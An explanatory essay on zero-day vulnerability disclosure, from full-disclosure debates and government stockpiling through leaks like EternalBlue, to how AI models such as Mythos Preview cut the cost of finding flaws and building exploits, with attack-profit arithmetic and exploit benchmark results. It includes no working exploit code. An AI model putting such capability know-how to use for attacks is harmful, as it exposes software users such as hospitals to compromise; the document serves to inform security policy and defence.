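# Zero-day disclosure and the danger of wide access to unpatched exploits in the age of AI

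## Zero-days, exploits and the ways flaws are disclosed

A zero-day is a software flaw that has no fix available yet. The name refers to the number of days the software's developers have had to repair it. Nearly all software contains flaws, and some of them let an attacker crash a machine, read its files or take control of it. Whoever finds such a flaw has to decide whom to tell and when, because a public warning helps users protect themselves but also alerts attackers. Security researchers have argued over that choice for decades. AI models can now find flaws and write the code to exploit them, so a company that releases such a model faces a similar choice about who gets access to the flaws.

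### The life of one flaw

Pixmill, an invented example, is a free library (ready-made code that other programs use) for opening image files. Two volunteers maintain it. A messaging app, an office suite and the display of a hospital scanner all use it. Every image file begins with a header that gives the picture's size. Pixmill sets aside memory for a picture of that size and then copies in the data without checking that they fit. If the header gives a small size but a lot of data follows, the data overwrite whatever lies next in memory.

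The missing check is a vulnerability, or flaw, which is a mistake in software that lets someone make the software do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is working code, or a method, that uses a vulnerability to gain some advantage. An exploit for Pixmill would be a picture whose surplus data land in the right place to make a phone run the attacker's instructions.

Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can be easy or close to impossible. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two flaws that a model from the AI company Anthropic found, both of which let an attacker write past the end of a space in memory. In FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers, the faulty code could copy 400 bytes from an incoming message into a space with room for 96, and an attacker could use the extra 304 bytes to take complete control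 of the machine. In FFmpeg, a video library, an attacker could write only a few bytes past the end of the space, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to build a working exploit from that.

On 1 March a researcher feeds Pixmill a malformed picture and the program crashes. Three days later the researcher writes privately to the two volunteers. *Roles in Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* is part of a guide from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps people handle such reports. It gives the usual names for the parties. The researcher is both the finder and the reporter. The vendor is whoever created or maintains the product. This is often a company, but here it is the two volunteers, whom the open-source world calls maintainers. The hospital is a deployer because it has to install the fix. A coordinator may step in to help, which is useful when one flaw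 is in many products, as Pixmill's is.

The maintainers first triage the flaw, checking whether it is real, new and serious. It then gets a record in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), with an identifier that lets the app's developers and the hospital's technicians know they mean the same flaw. (The FreeBSD flaw is CVE-2026-4747.) Many zero-days first come to light without an identifier, according to *An empirical analysis of zero-day vulnerabilities disclosed by the zero day initiative* (2025). This makes the risk harder to judge at the stage when a flaw is most dangerous. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that monthly CVE disclosures doubled in 2026.

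On 20 April one of the maintainers adds the missing check to Pixmill's public source code. The version that brings this patch to ordinary users comes out on 9 May, nineteen days later. That delay is realistic. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 security fixes for the Firefox browser and found the same median wait between public fix and release. During the wait anyone can compare the old code with the new and see which check was missing. Attackers call the technique patch diffing, and it also works, with more effort, on programs whose source code is secret.

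From 20 April, Pixmill's flaw is an n-day, a vulnerability that has a public patch but remains open on machines that have not installed it. The patch gap is the time users take to install a fix after its release. N-days cause a large share of the damage. The WannaCry worm of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft released the fix that would have stopped it.

The gap is short for the office computers in the example. According to Xiao and colleagues, Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's managed update service, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the devices in a fleet and forces a restart only on day 11, so the last office machine is safe around 20 May. The hospital scanner has to wait for a maintenance visit in November. A photo kiosk in a shopping centre never gets the patch because its manufacturer has gone out of business. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* notes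 that the industry calls this a "forever day", and also applies the term to products that a vendor has stopped supporting and to machines whose owners decide never to install the fix.

### Two senses of "zero-day"

Writers define "zero-day" differently, so they would disagree about whether and when Pixmill's flaw was one. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) uses the word for flaws previously unknown to the software's developers. By that definition, Pixmill's flaw stopped being a zero-day on 4 March, when the maintainers opened the researcher's message. Google's yearly review, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), reserves the word for vulnerabilities that someone maliciously exploited before a patch was publicly available. Nobody attacked Pixmill before the patch, so its flaw was never a zero-day by Google's definition.

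Charrier and colleagues at Google counted 90 zero-days for 2025, after 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Anthropic reported finding thousands in a few weeks with a single model. Google counted only flaws that attackers had been caught using, while Anthropic included flaws that presumably, for the most part, no attacker had ever used, so its larger figure does not show a surge in the kind Google counts. Google's figure is also a minimum. *Zero Day Attacks* (Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju, 2026) cites a measurement by Bilge and Dumitraş, who found that zero-days go undetected for 312 days on average before disclosure, so some of one year's attacks come to light only in the next.

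CERT/CC has tried to make the competing definitions exact by treating them as claims about the order of events. CERT/CC's *CVD Case State Model Introduction* splits the life of a flaw into two tracks that run in parallel. On the vendor's track, the vendor learns of the flaw (V), has a fix ready (F) and sees it deployed (D). On the public track, the public learns of the flaw (P), an exploit becomes public (X) and attacks occur (A). Writing P ≺ F for "P happens before F", the definitions in common use come out like this:

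| Term | Definitions in use |
|---|---|
| Zero-day vulnerability | neither V nor P has happened; or P ≺ V; or P ≺ F |
| Zero-day exploit | X ≺ V; or X ≺ F; or X ≺ P |
| Zero-day attack | A ≺ V; or A ≺ F; or A ≺ P |

Several of these can be true of the same flaw. CERT/CC points out that two people may then agree it is a zero-day without realising that they mean different things by the term.

Researchers in intrusion detection (software that watches a network for signs of attack) often use "zero-day" in another sense, to mean an attack that behaves in a way nobody has seen before. Jibunoh and colleagues checked that assumption against 42 incidents they had gathered and two public lists of 380 and 892 records. They concluded that real zero-day attacks are new because they exploit an undisclosed vulnerability, not because they behave in a new way. This is probably right, but the evidence is weaker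 than it looks because both public lists include only attacks that exploited a vulnerability. If so, a detector trained to notice odd behaviour may miss a zero-day attack that otherwise looks routine.

From here on, "zero-day" means a vulnerability that has no patch yet, whether or not the developer knows about it. An exploited zero-day is one that attackers used before a patch was available. Pixmill's flaw was a zero-day from the day the mistake entered the code, perhaps many years ago, until 20 April, but it was never an exploited zero-day.

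### What a finder can do with a flaw

Pixmill's researcher reported the flaw to the maintainers. One alternative was to keep it secret and perhaps use it, as governments do. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) recounts that the United States was one of the earliest and most prolific users of offensive cyber capabilities, partly by finding and exploiting zero-days. Some of the flaws were so dangerous that the National Security Agency's own hackers wanted to tell the vendors. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, government agencies now weigh together which flaws to report and which to keep. Keeping a flaw secret leaves every user of the software, including those in the country that keeps it, exposed to anyone else who finds it.

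The researcher could also sell the flaw, and what happens to it then depends on the buyer. The Zero Day Initiative pays independent researchers for flaws and reports them to the software's vendor to be patched. Commercial surveillance vendors want the flaw to stay open because they build spyware that exploits it. Their paying clients now include governments that could never have found a flaw in a phone's operating system themselves. For 2025, Charrier and colleagues attributed more exploited zero-days to these firms than to traditional state espionage groups, for the first time since Google began tracking them. They take this as a sign that the firms are giving a wider range of customers access to zero-days than ever before.

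The researcher chose coordinated disclosure, which means telling the vendor privately first and publishing after a fix or a deadline. The disclosure deadline is a set number of days after the private report, and it exists because vendors can stall. If Pixmill's maintainers had ignored the message of 4 March, a 90-day deadline would have run out on 2 June and the researcher would have published anyway. Ninety days is the common figure, according to *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), a survey on the disclose.io blog. Google's research team Project Zero did much to establish it, with a further 30 days for users to install a patch. CERT/CC's default is 45 days and the Zero Day Initiative's is 120. The blog also describes a weaker arrangement, in which the finder tells the vendor and the vendor alone decides whether the public ever hears of the flaw. Most programmes that pay for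 bug reports still require this arrangement.

AI companies have adopted coordinated disclosure for the flaws their models find, with some additions. Carlini and colleagues promise to publish within 135 days of reporting a flaw (90 days plus a further 45). In April 2026, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities they had found were still unpatched, so they withheld the details and published cryptographic hashes instead. A hash is a short string computed from a document. It reveals nothing useful about the contents, but once the document is released, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the document existed, unaltered, when the hash was published. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) described OpenAI's plan in October. The plan sets out five stages for fixing AI-found flaws and lets maintainers decide who learns of them first.

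Full disclosure means publishing the details of a flaw to everyone as early as possible, often without telling the vendor first. Under this approach, Pixmill's maintainers would have learned of the flaw on 1 March, at the same time as the public.

### What "access" can mean

"Wide access to zero-days" can mean access to the details of particular unpatched flaws, to working exploits, or to a model that can produce both on request. These differ enough that one person can sensibly favour publishing the details of Pixmill's flaw in June, object to anyone posting a working exploit the same day, and have no settled view on the model.

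The details fit in a sentence or two: Pixmill does not check the data against the header. A maintainer can write the patch from that, but an attacker still has to build the exploit, which takes skill and, as with FFmpeg, may not succeed.

A working exploit saves the attacker that work. It also helps defenders by showing how serious a flaw is. Carlini and colleagues say they might have judged the FreeBSD flaw unexploitable from reading the code, because a standard protection should have blocked it. Only the attempt to write an exploit revealed that the protection did not cover that piece of code.

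Details of a flaw and exploits for it both become less useful to an attacker as machines install the patch. A model remains useful because the attacker can use it to search the next library after Pixmill, and nobody, including the model's developer, knows in advance what it will find there. The developer's control depends on how the model is released. A company that runs the model on its own computers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and cut off a customer. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, the company can do none of these after release.

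The risk of disclosing a flaw depends as much on who receives the information as on what it contains. Disclosure to everyone reaches both a hospital's technicians and the people who would hold the hospital to ransom. If disclosure is limited to vetted defenders, somebody has to choose them, and whoever is left out stays exposed and may not know it. The recipient may also be an AI agent acting alone, meaning a model that reads code, runs programs and acts on the results with no person approving each step. Asking about its motives, as one would with a human applicant, is of limited use, and much of the risk depends on which systems it can reach. Carlini and colleagues ran their flaw-hunting agents in a container cut off from the internet, so an agent that wrote a working exploit could not send it anywhere. The same agent would pose a far greater risk with a network connection.

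This became urgent on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Under the name Project Glasswing, Anthropic instead gave it to a group of large technology firms and over 40 other organisations that look after critical software. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explained in May that the company had worried less about the model's ability to find flaws than about its ability to turn them into complete attacks. Disclosure rules had developed around one flaw, one finder and one vendor at a time, but this single product decision covered thousands of flaws, almost all of them unpatched. Anthropic also expected that models with similar abilities would soon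 spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. On 6 October it widened its own offer, with three tiers of access that security professionals could apply for.

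## The dispute over publishing unpatched flaws

In the 1980s, the usual practice was to keep unpatched flaws within a small, trusted circle, as Anthropic did in April 2026. Some researchers disliked the results and began publishing everything they found, and software companies objected that this helped criminals. For years both sides argued largely from anecdote, because nobody had measured what attackers did before and after a flaw became public. Some measurements now exist, but they all predate AI models that can find flaws at scale.

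### Why researchers began to publish

In the early years of computer networks, someone who found a flaw told the vendor privately and waited. CERT, the centre now called CERT/CC, opened in 1988 and turned this into a procedure. It checked each report, alerted the vendor, and published the details once a fix was available. In *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2001) explained that this worked badly because CERT would not publish without a fix, so vendors could leave a flaw unfixed without having to answer to their customers. Many flaws stayed open for years, and some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to go public.

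Bugtraq, an email list that began in 1993, gave those researchers an alternative. They could post complete details of a flaw there, sometimes with code that demonstrated it. The list became a standard reference, with more than 120,000 references to it in the public vulnerability databases, according to a press release for its relaunch this August (Bugtraq, 2026). In July 2002, Len Rose and John Cartwright started a rival list, Full Disclosure, for people who felt that Bugtraq had changed for the worse and wanted a list without moderators.

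Even supporters disagreed about how fast to publish. Richter (2002), in *Re: Announcing new security mailing list*, took full disclosure to mean handing over the information with a warning that it would probably leak within two weeks. Cartwright (2013), in *The Full-Disclosure FAQ*, did not think publishing every flaw was good, but held that anyone who went public should disclose everything.

Schneier (2007) makes the economic argument for publishing in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*. A flaw is largely an externality for the vendor because it mostly hurts the people who use the product, but bad publicity hurts the vendor too. Schneier recalled that researchers first sent details to vendors privately and were ignored. When researchers instead announced that a flaw existed but withheld the details, vendors called it "theoretical" and did nothing until a hacker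 exploited it, then quickly released a patch. Vendors began to fix flaws routinely only after researchers started publishing complete details.

Schneier's 2001 essay gives an example of how secrecy affects customers. Niels Ferguson, a security researcher, had found a flaw in Intel's system for encrypting digital video, but withheld the details for fear of prosecution under US copyright law. Intel dismissed the flaw as theoretical. Anyone thinking of buying the system had to take either Ferguson's word or Intel's.

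Two further arguments for publishing do not depend on how vendors behave. Attackers may already know about the flaw, in which case secrecy hides it only from their victims. Users who know about an unpatched flaw can also sometimes protect themselves by, for example, switching off the program or disconnecting the machine. Schneier conceded that publication informs attackers at the same time as everyone else, but thought the benefits usually far outweighed this harm. He gave no figures for either the benefits or the harm.

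### The reply, and the compromise

Microsoft replied in October 2001, after a year of damaging worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. Scott Culp, who ran the Microsoft team that handled reports of flaws, named five of them in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001) and put the damage in the billions of dollars. He agreed that the people who wrote the worms were criminals, but said that security researchers had given them the help they needed. His main evidence, quoted in a commentary from the University of Fribourg, was that every worm used a flaw for which someone had already published step-by-step instructions.

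Culp's list of worms is better evidence against publishing exploits than against publishing zero-days. Code Red, the first worm on the list, appeared about a month after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. Keeping that flaw secret until the patch was ready did not prevent the outbreak.

Schneier answered that flaws exist whether or not anyone publishes them, but he agreed with Culp that distributing exploits anyone could use was irresponsible and possibly criminal. He also opposed publishing hard-to-fix flaws in critical systems such as air traffic control. He wanted researchers to give the vendor a few weeks' notice and then publish on the date they had set.

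Behind these rules is an idea that Schneier called the window of exposure. Let D(t) be the danger from a flaw at time t. The window is the total danger over the flaw's life, or the area under the curve:

W = ∫ D(t) dt

D rises as more people learn of the flaw. It jumps by orders of magnitude when somebody writes an exploit, because people who could never have written it can still run it. It falls when a patch comes out, but never to zero, since many machines go unpatched. Supporters of secrecy try to keep D low, while supporters of publication accept a higher D in the hope that it will last for less time. For Pixmill, the invented image library, publishing on 1 March would have raised the danger at once, which would have been worth it only if the two volunteers had then finished their patch much sooner than 20 April, or if attackers were already using the flaw.

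Coordinated disclosure, which its inventors called "responsible disclosure", tries to get flaws patched early without exposing users to attack in the meantime. Schneier thought that threatening to publish a flaw worked almost as well as publishing it, provided that researchers really would publish. Shostack + Friends Blog's *"Faux" Disclosure* had already criticised him for overlooking this, arguing that vendors respond to the threat of disclosure and its effect on their customers. By 2007, then, the two were close to agreement, and the main open question was how long to give the vendor before publishing.

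A notice by smcalearney (2007), *seeking comments on disclosure articles*, summarised an essay by the security engineer Marcus Ranum, who rejected disclosure as a marketing ploy that had mainly created a grey market in exploits. In 2001, CERT gave vendors 45 days before it told the public about a flaw, but it told its paying subscribers immediately. Schneier himself warned that giving a group of insiders early notice creates its own problems.

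The compromise also fails when a researcher and a vendor fall out. A researcher who uses the names Chaotic Eclipse and Nightmare Eclipse has spent much of 2026 publishing unpatched Windows flaws in a quarrel with Microsoft. *The researcher Microsoft threatened just dropped a seventh Windows zero-day* (Constantin, 2026) described the June release, RoguePlanet, which used a flaw in Windows Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, to take full control of machines with every available patch. RoguePlanet appeared hours after Microsoft's monthly update, five weeks before the next regular one. A week later, *Microsoft says it's hard at work on a patch* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a fix was coming.

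The fix reportedly arrived on 30 June, about three weeks after publication and well within the usual 90 days. But according to *Après que Microsoft a menacé d'intenter une action en justice*, the researcher says the fix was incomplete and has published another exploit for the same weakness. TechRadar's *Microsoft's nemesis returns* counted that August release as the researcher's tenth zero-day. If the researcher is right, publication led to a quick but incomplete patch, and Windows users were exposed for about three weeks before it to an exploit that anyone could download.

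### Attacks before and after disclosure

*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) describes a way to find zero-day attacks after the fact. The antivirus company Symantec kept a record of the program files, harmless or not, that consenting customers downloaded. The record began in February 2008 and covered about 300 million files on 11 million Windows machines. Bilge and Dumitras listed malicious files that exploited publicly known flaws, then searched the record for them. If one had appeared on a machine before the flaw was disclosed, they had found a zero-day attack.

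They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to a zero-day attack. The attacks had run for between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, and those on 15 of the 18 flaws had reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million machines. These findings support Schneier's claim that attackers sometimes know about a flaw long before it is disclosed, but they cannot show how common this is. The method missed 24 of the 31 zero-days that Symantec's analysts had identified over the same years, because it could not follow attacks through web pages or documents, or malicious files that changed with each copy.

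After disclosure, the number of attacks using these flaws rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000, and the number of different malicious files rose by a factor of between 183 and 85,000. These increases strongly support Culp's side of the argument, but there are two reasons to discount them.

Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections after it. Antivirus firms usually learn to recognise an attack only once the flaw is public, so the two counts are not on the same scale. Still, this is unlikely to account for a 100,000-fold difference between them.

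The other reason is that disclosure often meant the release of a patch. Six of the 18 disclosure dates fall on the second Tuesday of a month, when Microsoft publishes its regular fixes. For those flaws, the later attacks were on people who had not yet installed an available patch. The study therefore shows that attackers follow public information closely, but it provides much less evidence about what happens when someone publishes a flaw that has no fix.

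Attackers also act in anticipation of disclosure. Bilge and Dumitras describe the exploit used in the 2011 break-in at the security company RSA. Attackers sent it to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw became public, apparently to get what they could out of it while it still worked.

A fairer test compares flaws that became public by different routes. *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2012) compared flaws disclosed through vulnerability markets, such as the Zero Day Initiative, with flaws disclosed in other ways. The companies that run these markets buy flaws, report them, and protect their own customers early. In two years of security alerts, attackers were less likely to exploit flaws that came through a market. They also made fewer attempts, and the exploits spread less. Some economists had warned that these markets would do more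 harm than good because information would leak to attackers through the customers.

An earlier conference version, Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2008), shows how such a study works and is more cautious. It drew on 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 client locations in 2006 and 2007. Of 1,252 flaws that the researchers could match to alerts, attackers had exploited 153. They used regression models to compare flaws from markets with the rest, allowing for differences such as how hard each flaw was to exploit. The results were mixed:

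| Outcome | Flaws from a market, compared with others |
|---|---|
| Exploited at any time in the study | no significant difference |
| Exploited within a week of disclosure | about a quarter of the risk, but only weakly significant (p < 0.10) |
| Daily number of alerts | about 28% lower (p < 0.01) |

The second result is weak because only 39 flaws were exploited within a week. The comparison group also mixed several kinds of disclosure, including flaws that CERT had handled privately and flaws that researchers had posted on Bugtraq, so this is not a direct comparison of secrecy and publication.

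Two side results in the 2008 version are more relevant to zero-days. The risk of exploitation was about half as high when a patch was available on the day of disclosure, and more than twice as high when a detection signature was available. A signature is the pattern that an intrusion detection system looks for. Ransbotham and colleagues took the higher risk as some evidence that attackers study signatures to work out the flaw. If so, even information meant only for defenders can help attackers. Another possible explanation is that defenders write signatures first for the flaws they most expect criminals to use.

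Two of the same researchers, Ransbotham and Mitra, then compared full disclosure with limited disclosure. They summarised the result for the LSE Business Review in *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?* (2016). After full disclosure, attacks started sooner and reached more of the firms in the data, but they also ended sooner, and the total number was about the same. If attempted attacks are a fair measure of danger, publication made Schneier's curve higher and shorter and left the area under it roughly unchanged. Ransbotham and Mitra think attackers gave up earlier because defenders put protections in place faster. They do not conclude that either policy is better.

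The same number of attacks can do more harm if they come earlier, because fewer machines are protected. The original study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), also found that full disclosure had a larger effect when researchers were reporting many flaws at once. It suggests that this is because attackers take advantage of defenders who are already busy. The finding matters more now because monthly CVE disclosures doubled in 2026.

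### Two leaks of working exploits

These studies mostly measured flaws that became public one at a time, often with few details. Twice in the 2010s, somebody published a collection of finished exploits for anyone to download.

Hacking Team was a company in Milan that sold spyware to governments. On 5 July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of its emails, invoices and source code. The files contained a working exploit for a flaw in Flash, the Adobe program that played video and games in most web browsers, and Adobe had no patch for it. Within about two days criminals had copied the exploit into exploit kits, which are ready-made tools that infect the computers of people who visit a malicious web page. Adobe released a patch on 8 July. Researchers searching the files found two more Flash flaws, which Adobe patched on 14 July, and a Windows flaw, which Microsoft fixed with an emergency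 patch on 20 July.

The leak fits Culp's argument in that a tool previously available only to Hacking Team and its clients reached ordinary criminals before any user could install a fix. It also fits Schneier's account, because it ended a secret exposure that might have gone on for years, and Adobe released a fix in three days, when researchers commonly allow 90. Users could also protect themselves in the meantime by switching Flash off, and Mozilla blocked it by default in Firefox until the fixes arrived. Much of this depended on the product. Adobe was a large company that could send out updates quickly, and most people could manage without Flash for a week. A hospital cannot switch off its scanner while it waits for a patch, and a project run by two volunteers may not be able to write one so quickly.

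The other leak came from a group that called itself the Shadow Brokers. In August 2016 it began publishing hacking tools that evidently came from the US National Security Agency (NSA). On 14 April 2017 it released EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows network file sharing that could take over a machine without its user clicking on anything. This time Microsoft had already released a patch, on 14 March, reportedly after the NSA learned of the theft and warned the company.

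By late April, internet scans were finding tens of thousands of machines with a back door from the same leak. WannaCry followed on 12 May. It used EternalBlue to spread by itself, encrypted the files on each machine and demanded a ransom. Within days it had infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and the health service in England had to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. Microsoft then gave all users a fix for Windows XP, which it had stopped supporting in 2014. But most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, and the patch for that had been available since March.

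The timing was close to what coordinated disclosure would allow. The exploit came out 31 days after the patch, one day more than Project Zero now gives users to install a patch before it publishes technical descriptions. But the Shadow Brokers published a working exploit, not just a description. Anyone with enough skill could have built one by patch diffing from 14 March, yet no worm using the flaw appeared until four weeks after EternalBlue was public. WannaCry's developers do not seem to have been especially careful. They had no reliable way to tell which victims had paid, and they left in a check for a web address that let a researcher halt the outbreak by registering it. One case proves little, but it looks very much as if they relied on EternalBlue because the exploit was the difficult part to build.

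### Flaws that governments keep

The Shadow Brokers could steal EternalBlue because the NSA had kept it, reportedly for more than five years, instead of reporting the flaw to Microsoft. Governments have serious reasons to keep flaws secret. A zero-day can let an intelligence agency read a foreign official's messages or let the police into a suspect's phone. Once the vendor patches the flaw, that access starts to disappear, and anyone who checks old records may discover where the agency used it. Reporting a flaw does not make rival states report theirs. It also does little to protect users if nobody else would have found the flaw, so the rate at which others rediscover flaws matters in this debate.

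One argument for reporting a flaw is that keeping it secret also leaves the agency's own country exposed. Another is that agencies can lose the exploits they keep. A stockpile limits access to very few people, but a single theft made the exploit used in WannaCry available to everyone. Two days after the WannaCry attack, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft to the US military having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen, and asked governments to report flaws to vendors rather than stockpile, sell or exploit them.

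The United States decides between the two through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. It dates from 2008 and 2009, but the public first saw it in 2016, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained a redacted version. After the Shadow Brokers affair the government published a fuller account, in November 2017. The steps are as follows:

1. An agency that finds a flaw notifies the secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends either releasing the information or restricting it.
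2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day.
3. Any agency with an interest in the flaw has five business days to agree or object.
4. If one objects, the agencies have seven business days to look for a consensus.
5. If they find none, an Equities Review Board votes. It meets monthly and includes the intelligence agencies as well as departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Energy, which have more reason to worry about American companies and infrastructure.

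The board is supposed to weigh how widespread the product is, how much people rely on it and how severe the flaw is. If it decides to disclose the flaw, the information should go to the vendor within seven business days where possible.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how often the government keeps a flaw secret. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say how long it had used them first. EternalBlue could count as disclosed by that measure, since Microsoft eventually learned of it.

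Critics also object that the NSA has a special position in the process, although it is the agency likely to lose most from disclosure. The rules include no ratings of each flaw's risk and do not firmly commit the government to disclosure by default. They also make an exception for non-disclosure agreements, so a company that sells the government an exploit can make secrecy a condition of the sale. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, runs a similar process. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner has overseen it from outside the agency since 2022.

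## How AI lowers the cost of finding and exploiting flaws

The people behind WannaCry took their exploit from a public leak. Attackers without a leaked exploit have to find a flaw and build the exploit themselves, or pay someone who can, and for many possible attacks that has cost more than the attack would bring in. In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model had found flaws and built exploits for them with almost no human help. Finding flaws was already cheap by then, and the larger change in 2026 was in building exploits.

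### When an attack pays

Finding a flaw costs an attacker some amount F, which includes all the searches that turn up nothing. Turning the flaw into an exploit that works reliably costs E. Running the operation costs O, which covers reaching the victims, avoiding detection, and collecting and laundering the money. Let G be the expected gain, meaning the takings multiplied by the chance of success. An attacker who wants a profit goes ahead when

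G > F + E + O

Suppose AI cuts F and E to a tenth and leaves O unchanged. The table shows the effect on four hypothetical attacks, in thousands of dollars.

| Attack | G | F | E | O | Profit before | Profit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransom from many firms through a common office server | 5,000 | 300 | 700 | 500 | +3,500 | +4,400 |
| Ransom from hospitals through Pixmill | 400 | 200 | 300 | 100 | −200 | +250 |
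| Payroll theft through a little-used accounting program | 60 | 50 | 50 | 20 | −60 | +30 |
| Card theft from photo kiosks | 30 | 20 | 20 | 40 | −50 | −14 |

The attack on the office server paid anyway. The hospital and payroll attacks now pay too. The kiosk attack still loses money because running it costs more than it brings in, so even a free exploit would not help. In general, the attacks that become worthwhile are those for which

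O + (F + E)/10 < G ≤ O + F + E

Many of the attacks that become profitable as costs fall will target software with few users. An attacker pays the cost of finding a flaw (F) and building an exploit (E) once, however many victims the exploit reaches. If each victim brings in g on average and costs o to attack, the attacker breaks even at (F + E)/(g − o) victims. With F + E at $500,000 and a margin of $5,000 per victim, that is 100 victims. If F and E fall tenfold, it is 10. Obscure programs have had some protection because they weren't worth an attacker's time, and cheaper exploits remove that protection.

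### Old prices and new costs

The market for exploits gives a rough idea of what F and E used to be. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, quote the prices that the broker Crowdfense offered in 2024:

| Target | Price offered |
|---|---|
| iPhone | $5–7 million |
| Android | up to $5 million |
| WhatsApp or iMessage | $3–5 million |
| Safari browser | up to $3.5 million |
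| Chrome browser | up to $3 million |

Exploit prices had multiplied over the preceding years as vendors made their products harder to attack. These prices are higher than the cost of developing an exploit because buyers also pay for exclusivity. They are also for exploits in some of the best-defended products in the world, and an exploit for Pixmill would sell for far less.

Carlini and colleagues report much smaller figures. They ran Mythos Preview a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000 in total. The runs found several dozen flaws, including a 27-year-old one that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Pesoli and colleagues calculate that if "several dozen" means 24 to 48, each finding cost at most $417 to $833. That excludes the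 time people spent checking the findings, and it is unknown how many of them an attacker could use.

The $833 and $5 million figures are not directly comparable, because the first is for a flaw that crashes a server and the second is for a tool that silently takes over a phone. The best like-for-like comparison comes from an experiment on Firefox. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's strongest public model in early 2026, made several hundred attempts to exploit flaws in the part of the browser that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. The attempts cost about $4,000 and produced two crude exploits, or about $2,000 each. Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced 181 exploits.

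Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.6 (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and that companies charge for). If it used as many tokens as Opus 4.6 had, its exploits cost about $110 each, roughly an eighteenth of the earlier cost. The estimate is crude, and only organisations that Anthropic had approved could buy at that price. Still, the estimated fall is larger than the tenfold fall in the invented example, at least for E.

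### What the tests measured

Several other tests compared the two models. They cover different parts of an attack, and most begin after somebody has found the flaw.

| Test | What the model starts with | What counts as success | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | a description of a past flaw | an input that triggers it | 83.1% | 66.6% |
| Firefox | flaws in the JavaScript engine | a working exploit | 181 times | 2 times |
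| ExploitBench | 41 past flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, with their patches | full control of the engine | 21 flaws | 0 flaws |
| ExploitGym | 898 past flaws in widely used software | running forbidden code within two hours | 157 flaws | 15 flaws |
| The Last Ones | a way into a simulated company network | all 32 steps to full takeover | 3 of 10 attempts | none |

CyberGym is the least informative of these tests. The model has to produce an input that crashes the old version of a program but not the patched one, which doesn't require finding a new flaw or gaining control of anything. Anthropic used the test to show how far ahead Mythos Preview was, but the lead may be smaller than it first looked. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, uses a later, revised score of 74% for Opus 4.6, which cuts the lead from about 16 points to 9. Epoch AI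 also suspects that the best models have almost reached the highest score the test allows. About 5% of the test's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and a model gets no credit for crashing the program through a different one.

The Firefox experiment concerns only E, and exploiting the flaws was easier than it would be in a real attack. Mozilla had already patched them, and the test program imitated part of the browser without its sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer. None of the 181 exploits would have taken over an ordinary user's machine by itself. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview once combined four flaws into an exploit that escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. This shows that such an escape is possible, but not how often Mythos Preview would succeed.

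ExploitBench, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, leaves an important defence switched on, the sandbox inside Chrome's JavaScript engine. According to Cheng and colleagues, Mythos Preview was the only model that could reliably get past it. Its lead looks smaller when partial progress counts. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) gives scores for the share of attack goals that each model reached: 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, a later public model. The other models could do much of the work of building an exploit but rarely finished it, and an unfinished exploit may be of no use to an attacker.

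ExploitGym covers more software, including the Linux kernel, but its main results come from runs with standard defences switched off. Its creators told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% of the 898 flaws can be exploited to produce the required result. On that estimate, Mythos Preview solved about a quarter of the solvable tasks in two hours each.

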